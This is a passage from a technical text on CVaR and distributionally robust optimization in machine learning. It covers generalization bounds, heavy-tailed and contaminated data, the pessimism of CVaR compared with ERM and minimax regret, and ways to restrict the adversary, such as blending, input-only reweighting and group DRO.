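For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, (ℓ − η)₊ at the best threshold η is at most 1 and is positive for at most a fraction α of cases, so its variance is at most α. Its average over n examples therefore has a standard error of at most √(α/n), which becomes 1/√(αn) after dividing by α. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, twenty times the bound of 0.005 for the average loss.

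Every method must sometimes have an excess CVaR of at least order 1/√(αn) after seeing n examples. Levy and colleagues proved this by constructing pairs of data distributions that are hard to tell apart but require different models. Their method with occasional large batches achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors for bounded convex losses with bounded gradients. The 1/(α√n) in the guarantee for threshold descent therefore matches the lower bound's dependence on n but is larger by a factor of 1/√α.

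A learner who chooses among many models needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. For a finite set of models H and losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues bound the difference between sample CVaR and true CVaR by

(1/α) √(log(2|H|/δ)/n)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 models, n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.3, which is useless for losses that can't exceed 1. Their proof contains a better bound for the direction that matters most. The true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most √(5 log(6|H|/δ)/(αn)), which is 0.76 here. The corresponding figure for the average loss is about 0.02.

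Counting models is of little use for a neural network, which can represent far too many. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) instead measure how strongly the trained model depends on its sample. They consider n pairs of examples, where a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set, and the other goes into a validation set. The quantity I is the information that the model's predictions on all 2n examples carry about the tosses. It is zero if the predictions don't depend on the tosses and large if the network has memorised its training set.

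The difficulty with CVaR is that the best threshold on the validation set differs from the one on the training set. Their bound allows for this by comparing the two CVaRs after optimising each threshold separately. Changing one loss between 0 and 1 moves the CVaR of n examples by at most 1/(αn), and with their stability lemma this limits the expected gap between validation and training CVaR to

(1/α) √(2I/n)

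The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but it still has the full factor of 1/α. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, it falls below 0.1 only if I is less than 0.005 nats, under a hundredth of the information in a coin toss. A complete guarantee must also relate validation CVaR to true CVaR, because the CVaR of a finite validation set is too low on average, for the same reason that a mini-batch's CVaR is.

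### Heavy tails and contaminated data

Bounded losses are a convenient assumption, but CVaR is most useful where rare losses can be enormous. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is at most some number M, where λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows a heavier tail, and below λ = 1 the variance may be infinite. For models of complexity d, the model with the lowest sample CVaR then has an excess CVaR of at most

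(C/α) M^(1/(1+λ)) ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C depends only on λ. A lower bound with the same powers of α and n shows that no other method can improve on them under this assumption.

As λ approaches 1, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. It takes 8 times as much at λ = 0.5 and 32 times as much at λ = 0.25. The dependence on α is also worse than the 1/√α for bounded losses, because tail losses can grow as α shrinks even when M is fixed. With λ = 1, losses confined to the worst fraction α can be as large as √(M/α).

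If successive examples depend on each other but the dependence fades quickly with time, the same bounds hold with n replaced by n/log n. For example, 10,000 such observations give the same bounds as about 1,100 independent ones.

A learner can reduce the influence of individual extreme losses by replacing the ordinary average with a robust mean. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, use half of the data to estimate VaR. In the other half, they set every loss below that estimate to zero, take a robust mean of the results, and divide by α. One suitable robust mean is the median of means. It is computed by splitting the examples into blocks, averaging each block, and taking the median of the averages, so a single huge loss can distort only one block's average.

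If the loss has a finite variance and its distribution is neither too flat nor too steep around VaR, the error of this estimate is of order (1/α)√(log(1/δ)/n). If all we assume is finite variance, a plain average can need far more data for the same confidence. To have enough tail examples for the guarantee to hold at α = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, each half must contain at least about 2,150 examples. To train a model, Holland and Haress run several SGD processes on separate data and use the robust estimate to choose among the results.

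Contamination is a different problem because some of the extreme losses are not real. Mulumudi and colleagues combine truncation with the median of means and apply both to the threshold formula to protect both the model and the threshold. For corruptions chosen without knowledge of the sample, they prove an error bound with two parts. One shrinks as the sample grows, and the other, which no method can remove, depends on the amount of contamination.

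They also show that the choice of model can be unstable when the data are clean. Under heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can change which model has the lowest sample CVaR, even if one model is clearly best on the true distribution. The probability of such a change falls only as a power of n. One observation can have this much influence because the sample CVaR averages only the largest αn losses. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, raising one loss in the tail by 50 raises the sample CVaR by 0.5 but the average loss by only 0.005. If two models' CVaRs differ by 0.4, that one loss is enough to reverse their order.

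## Why the solutions are pessimistic

Even with unlimited clean data, a learner that finds the exact model with the lowest CVaR can do worse than one that uses ERM, because the lowest-CVaR model is optimized for a distribution that may never occur. Sampling error and contaminated data can also keep a learner from finding that model.

The constant-prediction example shows how this happens. The data are 90 per cent zeros and 10 per cent tens, the loss is squared error, and α = 0.2. ERM predicts θ = 1, and minimising CVaR gives θ = 5. The adversary can choose any distribution in which tens make up between 0 and 50 per cent of the cases. If their share is q, the average loss of a prediction θ is

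100q(1 − q) + (θ − 10q)²

The first term is the variance, which the learner can't avoid. The second term is the extra loss from predicting something other than the mean, which is 10q. The table also includes θ = 2.5, which is halfway between the best predictions for the two extreme shares.

| Share of tens | Lowest possible loss | θ = 1 (ERM) | θ = 2.5 | θ = 5 (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
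| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 11.25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 17 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 25 | 21.25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 33 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 41 | 31.25 | 25 |

The row for 0.1 gives the average losses on the original data, and the row for 0.5 gives each prediction's CVaR.

### Three complaints

People who call CVaR training pessimistic may mean that the value of its objective overestimates a model's loss in use. CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss under every distribution in the adversary's set, so it can be far above the loss in use. The ERM prediction has a CVaR of 41, but its average loss is 9 if the proportions stay the same. This gap matters to a bank that holds capital in proportion to CVaR, but it need not affect the choice of model, because a figure that is too high for every model can still rank them correctly.

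The robust model may also fit an implausible distribution. At a saddle point, it is the ERM solution for the worst-case distribution Q*. Here tens make up half of Q*, five times their share of the data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* objects that the high-loss examples in Q* may form a "contrived" set that matches no meaningful real-world group.

The complaint most relevant to choosing a model is about regret, which is a model's loss on the distribution that occurs minus the lowest loss any allowed model has on it. If the proportions stay the same, the CVaR prediction has a loss of 25 when 9 was possible, so its regret is 16.

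These faults can occur separately. The prediction θ = 5 has a loss of 25 whatever the share of tens, so its CVaR forecasts the loss accurately, but its regret is large. The opposite happens with the values −2, 0, 0 and 2 at α = 0.5, where Q* contains only the outer values and the CVaR of 4 is twice the average loss. But θ = 0 is the best constant for both Q* and the data, so a learner who prepares for Q* has no regret if the data stay the same.

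### Excess risk

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measures pessimism by what it calls excess risk. For a learner that has chosen a model ĥ and a threshold η̂, this is

sup over w of | inf over (h, η) of R(h, η, w) − R(ĥ, η̂, w) |

For each weighting w, the difference compares the learner's choice with the best choice for that weighting. If the weights average α, the threshold drops out and R is the average loss under a distribution Q. The difference is then the regret of ĥ on Q, and excess risk is the largest regret over all distributions in the set. The definition uses the largest regret because the learner doesn't know which distribution will occur.

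Weights with any other average have to be left out because they don't correspond to a distribution, and because the difference is infinite for them if η is unbounded.

In the example, the regret of θ is (θ − 10q)², where 10q can be anything from 0 to 5. The largest regret is therefore the squared distance from θ to the farther end of that range.

| Prediction | Average loss on the data | CVaR | Largest regret |
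|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 (ERM) | 9 | 41 | 16 |
| θ = 2.5 (minimax regret) | 11.25 | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| θ = 5 (CVaR) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each of the three predictions is optimal by one criterion. The CVaR solution is the most pessimistic by the excess-risk definition, and its regret is largest when there are no tens.

Minimising the worst loss doesn't minimise the worst regret because part of the loss is unavoidable. When the share of tens rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the loss of the ERM prediction rises by 32. Half of that rise comes from the variance, which increases from 9 to 25 whatever the prediction, but CVaR counts all of it. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), a study of where to position facilities before demand is known, makes a similar objection to standard DRO. DRO protects total cost, so much of its protection goes to a part of that cost that all decisions share.

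Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use two distributions to show the effect of unavoidable loss. Every value is 0.1 in the quiet distribution, while values in the noisy one are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared loss.

| Prediction | Loss on quiet distribution | Loss on noisy distribution |
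|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Both predictions do worst on the noisy distribution, so a learner who minimises the worst loss compares them only on that distribution and picks 0.6. Compared with the other prediction, this lowers the loss by 0.03 if the noisy distribution occurs and raises it by 0.21 if the quiet one does. The CVaR adversary can create a noisy distribution. In a set of photographs, for example, it can put its weight on those too blurred for any model to classify.

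### Is regret a better objective?

Agarwal and Zhang propose choosing the model with the smallest worst-case regret, but they also give an example in which this works badly. Models A, B and C have these losses on two distributions, where ε is a tiny positive number:

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
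| C | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects B, although C is almost as good on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2. Model A causes the problem, because B and C are judged against its perfect result on distribution 1. Minimising the worst loss selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

Minimax regret can also give a learner less protection than ERM. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that a minimax-regret decision gives equal importance to good and bad scenarios, so it may give up protection against the worst case to do better in the best case. This happens in the constant-prediction example at α = 0.8, where the share of tens can rise only from 10 to 12.5 per cent but can fall to 0. The best predictions range from 0 to 1.25, and minimax regret picks the midpoint, 0.625, which is below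 the ERM prediction of 1. Its CVaR is 11.33, compared with 11 for ERM and 10.94 for the CVaR solution. In this example, minimax regret is more optimistic than ERM whenever α is above one half.

*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) recommends minimizing regret to get less conservative controllers with more balanced performance, but notes that the worst-case expected cost may be higher. In the example at α = 0.2, that cost rises from 25 to 31.25.

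Minimax regret is also harder to compute. The learner must know the lowest possible loss under every distribution in the set, and the running time of Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm is proportional to the number of distributions. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the CVaR set has about 10¹⁴⁰ extreme points. Kurtz and van Parys note that minimax regret can be intractable even when the original problem is a simple linear program.

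ERM can have a large worst-case regret too. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies linear regression with an adversary that can move the data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε. As ε approaches 0, the worst-case regrets of ERM, DRO and minimax regret are all within constant factors of the best possible. At a fixed ε, ERM's regret can be arbitrarily large even on well-conditioned problems. DRO's regret stays within a factor of the best possible that depends on the number of inputs and outputs, and this factor is constant when there is a single output. The result doesn't carry over directly to CVaR, whose adversary only reweights the data, but it shows that a method can have more regret than necessary and still be much safer than ERM.

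### How much average loss CVaR can cost

The price of CVaR training has a general limit if losses are never negative. Let h_C be the model with the lowest CVaR and h_E the model with the lowest average loss. Then

E[ℓ(h_C)] ≤ CVaR(h_C) ≤ CVaR(h_E) ≤ (1/α)E[ℓ(h_E)]

The first inequality holds because the average over the worst cases is at least the average over all cases. The second holds because h_C minimizes CVaR. The third holds because the adversary can multiply each case's weight by at most 1/α, so the average of non-negative losses grows by at most the same factor. The average loss of the CVaR solution is therefore at most 1/α times the best achievable average.

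In the example, the four quantities are 25, 25, 41 and 45. The loss increases by a factor of 25/9, or about 2.8, which is below the limit of 5.

No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on a fraction α of the cases and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.99 on every case. A has a CVaR of 1 and B has a CVaR of 0.99, so CVaR training picks B, even though B's average loss is 0.99/α times A's. At α = 0.01, B's average loss is 99 times as high as A's, while its CVaR is 1 per cent lower.

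The limit also implies that if the best average loss is 0, the CVaR solution has an average loss of 0. CVaR can make the average loss much higher only if even the best model has substantial losses, because the data are noisy or the models are too simple.

The same argument works with any model in place of h_E, since no model's CVaR is below that of h_C. A learner can therefore bound the average loss of the CVaR solution before training a robust model by computing the CVaR of models it already has. If the model class includes a binary classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half, its logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every example, so the average loss of the CVaR solution is at most 0.69 for every α. The average loss of threshold descent came close to this limit in the Adult experiment of Curi and colleagues.

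These bounds apply to the exact CVaR solution and the distribution used in training. They also concern only the training loss, and a classifier with a logistic loss close to ln 2 on every example can have almost any accuracy.

### Caution that changes no decisions

In classification, CVaR training can be pessimistic without making the classifier more robust. Zhai and colleagues showed that the CVaR of a deterministic classifier under the 0–1 loss is min{1, e/α}, where e is its error rate. Ranking classifiers by CVaR is therefore the same as ranking them by ERM, except that all classifiers with error rates of α or higher have a CVaR of 1.

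In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) had already proved a result of this kind for adversaries limited by an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(dQ/dP) over the data, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The 0–1 loss treats every error equally, so an optimal strategy for the adversary is to give all errors one weight and all correct classifications another. The worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, and it rises with that rate up to a maximum of 1.

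The proof requires an adversary who can reweight each example separately, and this freedom can lead CVaR to favour a model that does worse on a minority group. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 100 of them from a minority group, and α = 0.1. Model A makes 50 errors, 40 of them in the minority group. Model B makes 60 errors, 10 of them in that group. CVaR is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so it favours A, although A errs on 40 per cent of the minority and B on only 10 per cent. The worst tenth of the data for A consists of its 50 errors and any 50 other examples, so it needn't resemble the minority group. The theorem shows that the worst-case error over such a broad set of distributions can't reflect an improvement on the minority group if overall accuracy falls, but it doesn't rule out that robust training can produce such an improvement.

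#### Training on a smoother loss

Learners usually train on a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as logistic loss, so CVaR and ERM can give different models. Hu and colleagues proved two further theorems for this case. One assumes that f is differentiable, that the true distribution is known and that the learner can choose any measurable function. Under these assumptions, for common losses, the robust classifier predicts the same classes as the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution.

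The other theorem applies to models of limited flexibility, including neural networks with a single output, and to finite samples. By this theorem, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which gives high-loss examples more relative influence. Robust training therefore amounts to ordinary training with a different loss, and it usually still optimizes for the lowest error on the training distribution.

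The threshold formula for CVaR gives the steeper loss directly. With η at its optimal value, the model minimises the average of (ℓ − η)₊, which is ERM with that loss. Whether the new loss still favours the more likely class depends on η. In binary classification with logistic loss, an example on the decision boundary has a loss of ln 2. If η is below ln 2, the new loss still slopes towards the correct class at the boundary, so a learner with unlimited data and unrestricted models predicts the same classes as ERM with the logistic loss. This condition on η always holds if the CVaR model misclassifies less than a fraction α of the examples, counting ties as errors, because less than a fraction α then have a loss of ln 2 or more. If η is ln 2 or higher, the new loss is flat at the boundary, and a classifier that gives both classes equal probability on every example has zero loss.

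The objective changes the predicted probabilities. Löhr and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. Predicting 0.61 and 0.39 minimises the average excess of the log loss over this threshold. If all inputs had these class probabilities, the threshold would correspond to α ≈ 0.51. The adversary could raise the share of the rarer class from 0.2 to 0.2/0.51 ≈ 0.39, and the learner would predict the resulting probabilities. The more likely class stays the same, but the average log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59. At α = 0.4 or less, the adversary could make the classes equally common, and the learner would predict one half for both.

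The theorem of Hu and colleagues about unrestricted models doesn't cover ties of this kind, because its proof assumes that one class is strictly preferred. With the same 0.8 and 0.2 and a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.5, the adversary can again make the classes equally common, so the robust prediction is one half and doesn't determine a class. Near-ties may also explain part of the drop in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.71 on Adult, since tiny errors in the probabilities can then determine the predicted class.

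Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.5. Robust training had a higher test error than ERM on all eight. The difference was 0.1 percentage points on one dataset and 5.6 on another. When an adversary could change only the proportions of the classes, robust training had a higher error than ERM on five datasets and a lower error on two. They suggest that the steeper loss made the classifiers too sensitive to outliers.

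In regression, unlike classification, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, so a steeper loss can make a model more robust by the relevant standard. In the constant-prediction example, CVaR training reduces the squared error when tens become much more common, but the model remains sensitive to outliers.

### Why mislabelled examples attract weight

The unrestricted adversary selects examples by their losses alone, and mislabelled examples tend to have high losses under a good model. Suppose a binary classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. Its log loss is 0.01 if the recorded label is correct and 4.6 if the label is wrong. A correctly labelled example for which the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the adversary selects the mislabelled example first.

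Mislabelled examples become a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels in a binary problem are wrong and the classifier gets the true class wrong 8 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is wrong. Mislabelled examples then make up 19 per cent of its apparent errors. When its true error rate falls to 1 per cent, they make up 67 per cent, because most of the genuine mistakes have left the tail while the mislabelled examples remain.

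A model that can't memorise individual examples must be less confident under CVaR than under ERM. If there are two classes and the correct one is obvious, but 2 per cent of labels are wrong, ERM learns to give the correct class a probability of 0.98. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the share of wrong labels to 20 per cent, so the CVaR solution gives the correct class a probability of only 0.8. At α = 0.04 or less, it gives each class a probability of one half.

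A flexible network can reduce its loss by memorising the wrong labels. According to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, the weighting forces the network to do this, so it learns the true function less well. The paper's experiments with deliberately altered labels are consistent with this claim.

In the constant-prediction example, suppose that every ten is a zero recorded incorrectly. The correct values are then all zeros, so a prediction θ has loss θ², which is 1 for ERM, 6.25 for minimax regret and 25 for CVaR. If the tens were genuine and became much more common, the CVaR prediction would be right. CVaR training can't distinguish the two cases because the recorded losses are the same in both. Distinguishing errors from a neglected minority requires outside information, such as a second opinion on the labels or the assumption, used by some methods for restricting the adversary, that real groups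 share some simple feature.

### When caution is worth its price

Defenders of CVaR reply that it is meant to be cautious. If the share of tens rises to one half, the worst case, the CVaR prediction has a loss of 25, which is the lowest any prediction could achieve. The loss is 41 for ERM and 31.25 for minimax regret. ERM and CVaR have equal losses when tens make up 30 per cent of the cases, three times their original share.

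Whether the extra loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely such a rise is. For a fixed prediction, the average loss is linear in the share of tens, so a learner minimising expected loss needs to know only the expected share. If there is a 75 per cent chance that nothing changes and a 25 per cent chance that tens rise to one half, their expected share is 20 per cent and the best prediction is θ = 2. The CVaR prediction of 5 is best only if the share is certain to reach one half, the highest value in the set.

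There may be good reason to consider more than the expected loss. If an average loss above 30 would bankrupt a firm, only the CVaR prediction of the three rules out bankruptcy. Löhr and colleagues argue the same for medicine, where a treatment policy must do well on average and avoid catastrophic outcomes for individual patients.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that it is hard to answer the charge of excessive caution without measuring what the caution buys. Their measure is worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected cost rises as the adversary's set begins to grow. If the size of the CVaR set is taken to be 1/α − 1, which is 0 for ERM, this sensitivity is the average loss minus the smallest loss, because the adversary starts by removing the mildest cases. In the constant-prediction example, for θ between 0 and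 5, this gives

- average loss = 9 + (θ − 1)²
- sensitivity = 10 − 2θ
- CVaR = average loss + (1/α − 1) × sensitivity

The last equation is exact when α is at least 0.1. At α = 0.2, it gives 9 + 4 × 8 = 41 for ERM, as before.

Each increase of 1 in θ lowers the sensitivity by 2 but adds more to the average loss than the one before. Going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 adds 1, while going from 4 to 5 adds 7. The first steps away from ERM therefore add little to the average loss, and most of the increase comes with the last reductions in sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off and using it to choose the size of the set. They warn that a conventional confidence level such as 95 per cent need not give good results on new data. They add that a robust solution can't be relied on to lower the average loss on new data, and that any such gain is likely to be small.

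The right α depends on how much the proportions can change. If tens can become at most three times as common, α should be 1/3, and the CVaR prediction is θ = 3. Its loss is 21 if the share of tens reaches 30 per cent and 13 if nothing changes. With α = 0.2, the loss would be 25 in both cases, because the prediction would guard against a rise that can't happen. If α is too large, the CVaR no longer bounds the loss. At α = 0.4, the prediction is 2.5 and the CVaR is 18.75, but the loss would be 31.25 if tens rose to one half.

 

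Very small values of α also make the guarantee uninformative. Below α = 0.2 the prediction stays at 5, the midpoint between the two values, however rare the tens are in the distributions the adversary can choose. Kurtz and van Parys describe the same effect for a hub that must serve customers in an uncertain pattern. If the uncertainty set contains every pattern, the robust location is the centre of the region, wherever the customers live.

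The size of the shift alone does not determine whether CVaR is too pessimistic, because CVaR also assumes that the cases with the highest losses become more common. A group whose average loss matches the overall average can grow fivefold without raising the overall average. When plausible groups are known, a learner can compare their average losses with CVaR. If CVaR is far above the highest of these averages, it mostly protects against mixtures of cases from different groups.

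Validation data from the original distribution can't answer these questions because, sampling error aside, ERM has the lower average loss on such data. Records of past shifts, such as data from later years or from hospitals that supplied no training examples, are more useful because they show how far the proportions have moved and whether the cases that became more common had high losses.

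## Ways to restrict the adversary

CVaR training is too pessimistic when it guards against distributions that can't occur. A learner who knows something about the possible shifts can forbid some of the adversary's weightings. This never raises a model's worst-case loss, because the adversary chooses from a smaller set. But the worst-case loss then no longer bounds the loss under the excluded shifts.

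### Blending CVaR with the average loss

The simplest restriction is to minimise a blend of the two objectives,

λE[ℓ(h)] + (1 − λ)CVaR(h)

where λ is between 0 and 1. CVaR is the highest value of E[rℓ] over density ratios r that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. The blend is therefore the highest value of E[sℓ], where s = λ + (1 − λ)r. The new ratio s also averages 1, and it lies between

λ and λ + (1 − λ)/α

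Conversely, any ratio s in this range that averages 1 comes from the allowed ratio r = (s − λ)/(1 − λ). The blend is therefore DRO with a floor on the density ratio and a reduced cap.

For the ten losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, with α = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The worst distribution gives probability 0.25 to each of the losses 8 and 5, 0.15 to the loss of 3, and 0.05 to each of the other seven. Its average loss is 3.9, halfway between the mean of 2 and the CVaR of 5.8. Keeping the cap of 2.5 but removing the floor gives CVaR at α = 0.4, which is 4.5.

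The blend is justified if no part of the population will shrink below λ times its present share or grow by more than the new cap. It no longer protects against larger changes. In particular, it bounds the loss of a population in which a group has become more common, but not the loss of that group on its own.

In the constant-prediction example (90 per cent zeros, 10 per cent tens, squared loss, α = 0.2), ERM predicts 1, CVaR predicts 5, and an equal blend of the two predicts 3. The blend's average loss is 13, compared with 25 for CVaR. The floor makes no difference here, because CVaR alone with α = 1/3 has the same cap of 3 and gives the same prediction. The floor does matter in the earlier linear regression, where CVaR gave the easy examples no weight and left the coefficient b undetermined between −10 and 10. Any positive λ gives those examples some weight and makes b = 0 the only solution.

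The blend also tightens the general limit on how much robustness can raise the average loss. If losses are never negative, the blended solution's average loss is at most λ + (1 − λ)/α times the lowest achievable, by the same argument that gave a limit of 1/α for CVaR. At α = 0.01, an equal blend (λ = 0.5) lowers the limit from 100 to 50.5.

### Reweighting inputs but not labels

A blend still lets the adversary give extra weight to mislabelled examples. The input-only adversary of Duchi and colleagues can't do this if the errors are unrelated to the input, because its weights depend only on the average loss at each input.

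In the earlier problem, where the class is obvious and 2 per cent of labels are wrong at random, CVaR training at α = 0.1 lowered the predicted probability of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.8. If the adversary can reweight only inputs, every input still has 2 per cent wrong labels, and the prediction stays at 0.98. Noise that depends on the input remains a problem, because the adversary can put more weight on photographs too blurred for anyone to classify.

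This restriction does not protect the learner against changes in the relation between input and label. The constant-prediction example has no inputs, so the adversary has no effect and the learner predicts 1, as under ERM.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a line through the origin, fitted under absolute loss. In 15 per cent of cases, the input x is between −1 and 0 and the label is exactly |x|. In the rest, x is between 0 and 1 and the label is x plus standard normal noise. The line with slope 1 fits the larger group best, with an average loss of 0.80, and has an average loss of 1 on the smaller group. At α = 0.15, an adversary that reweights whole examples puts three quarters of its weight on noisy cases in the larger group, and CVaR is 1.89. An adversary that reweights only inputs puts most of its weight on the smaller group, and the worst-case average loss is 1.16,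 much closer to that group's actual loss.

Usually each input appears only once, so the learner can't observe its average loss. If several annotators label each input, the learner can average their losses. For n inputs with m labels each and a fixed model, Duchi and colleagues bound the error of the estimated objective by a constant times

(M/α) √((1 + log(1/δ))/min{m, n})

where losses lie between 0 and M and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With three annotators per photograph, the bound does not improve beyond n = 3, however many photographs there are.

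When each input has only one label, the learner can require the weights to vary smoothly with the input. The adversary can then give weight to a noisy example only by also giving weight to its neighbours, whose labels may be correct. But smooth weights can't exactly pick out a group with a sharp boundary, so the restricted adversary's value can be too low to bound that group's loss. Duchi and colleagues proved that the bound holds for groups whose density ratio is smooth enough.

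They prefer a more cautious objective, which replaces the average excess over η in the threshold formula with

(E[(c(X) − η)₊ᵖ])^(1/p)

Here c(X) is the average loss at input X, and p is above 1 and at most 2. This is never smaller than the average excess, so the objective is an upper bound on the one it replaces. The sample version lets the learner transfer loss between examples before measuring the excess, with a penalty that grows with the distance between their inputs. These transfers spread an isolated large loss over nearby examples. If the penalty is too large for transfers to be useful, the learner can only reweight whole examples.

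The statistical guarantee for this method is weak because the error bound shrinks only as n^(−(p − 1)/(d + 1)) for d input variables. With p = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found that the method performed much better than the bound on problems with many inputs, and conjectured that the rate is too conservative. In a simulation with one input, they trained several versions for the worst 15 per cent of cases and tested them on the worst 5 per cent. Only the version with the p-th power performed reasonably.

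### Bounding the bias of a sample

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) addresses changes in the relation between input and label. One example is an online health survey that gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression. People who answer such surveys may differ from others of the same age, sex and region in ways the survey doesn't record.

One model of sampling bias compares a person's chance of entering the sample with the average chance among people with the same inputs. The ratio of the two must lie between 1/Γ and Γ, where Γ ≥ 1 is the largest bias the learner wants to guard against. The density ratio of the labels at each input then has the same bounds. These bounds give the adversary the same choices as a blend of the average loss, with weight λ = 1/Γ, and the CVaR at α = 1/(Γ + 1), applied at each input separately. At Γ = 2, the learner minimises half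 the average loss plus half the CVaR at α = 1/3.

Each input needs its own threshold a(x), so the learner trains one network to predict and another to output thresholds. Together they minimise the average of

(1/Γ)ℓ + (1 − 1/Γ)a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ)(ℓ − a(x))₊

If the prediction network can fit each input separately, the solution does not depend on how common each input will be. The learner can then ignore changes in the input distribution, as long as the training data covers every input that will occur. A less flexible model needs a weighted version of this loss.

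An example from the paper compares this method with a bound on the ratio for whole examples. The input is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The label is ±10 at input 1 and ±4 at input 0, and it is positive with probability 2/3 at both inputs. Under squared loss, the predictions are as follows.

| Γ | Input 0, bound at each input | Input 1, bound at each input | Input 0, bound on whole examples | Input 1, bound on whole examples |
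|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The bound at each input moves both predictions towards 0, which is the right correction if sampling bias has made positive labels too common. With a bound on whole examples, the adversary puts its extra weight on input 1, where errors are largest. Both labels at input 0 get the minimum weight, so the prediction there doesn't change. At Γ = 1.5 the prediction for input 1 is below the one for input 0, although the labels differ only in scale.

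In experiments on hospital stays and health surveys, Sahoo and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between accuracy on the sample and on the target population than the bound on whole examples does. Their method is less resistant to label noise than Duchi and colleagues' approach, because its adversary can multiply the share of wrong labels at an input by as much as Γ. An adversary that reweights only inputs can't change that share.

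Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, apply the same model to choosing treatments using data from a randomised trial whose volunteers may not represent future patients. They also change the objective, because some distributions in the set may be bad for every treatment policy. One alternative is minimax regret. Another maximises the worst-case improvement over the current policy, so the decision maker changes a patient's treatment only if the change helps under every allowed bias.

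### Naming the groups

In group DRO, the adversary can change the proportions of the labelled groups but must give all members of a group the same weight. So if 2 per cent of the labels in each group are wrong, the adversary can't raise that share. In the earlier example, minimising CVaR selected a model that erred on 40 per cent of a minority over one that erred on 10 per cent, whereas group DRO selects the model with the 10 per cent error.

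Group DRO's adversary, which can only reweight named groups, is the right one if a shift changes only the proportions of those groups. A model can still do badly on an unnamed group, such as one defined by a combination of named traits. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a test of this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Group DRO was trained on 16 groups, each defined by one demographic identity and a toxicity label. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 70 to 63 per cent when the evaluation added groups defined by two identities.

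In one respect, group DRO gives the adversary more power than CVaR does, because it doesn't cap the density ratio. The adversary can put all its weight on a group of 20 people among 10,000, which raises their weight by a factor of 500. This protects groups smaller than α, but their average loss is hard to estimate. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives an error bound for group DRO that shrinks with the total number of examples n, but the proof applies a concentration bound to each group as if it had n members. The bound should depend on the group's size instead, which would make it ten times as large for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data.

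When the groups are unlabelled, a learner can try to infer them. GEORGE and BPA, which the paper uses for comparison, cluster the examples by a trained network's internal features and then reweight whole clusters. This works only if the clusters match the groups that matter.

### Discarding the highest losses

Another way to deal with wrong labels is to discard the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and compute CVaR on the rest. Zhai and co-authors proposed such a method in 2021, called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation). For the ten losses, discarding the loss of 8 and averaging the worst third of the other nine gives (5 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3.33, compared with a CVaR of 5.33 for all ten at α = 0.3.

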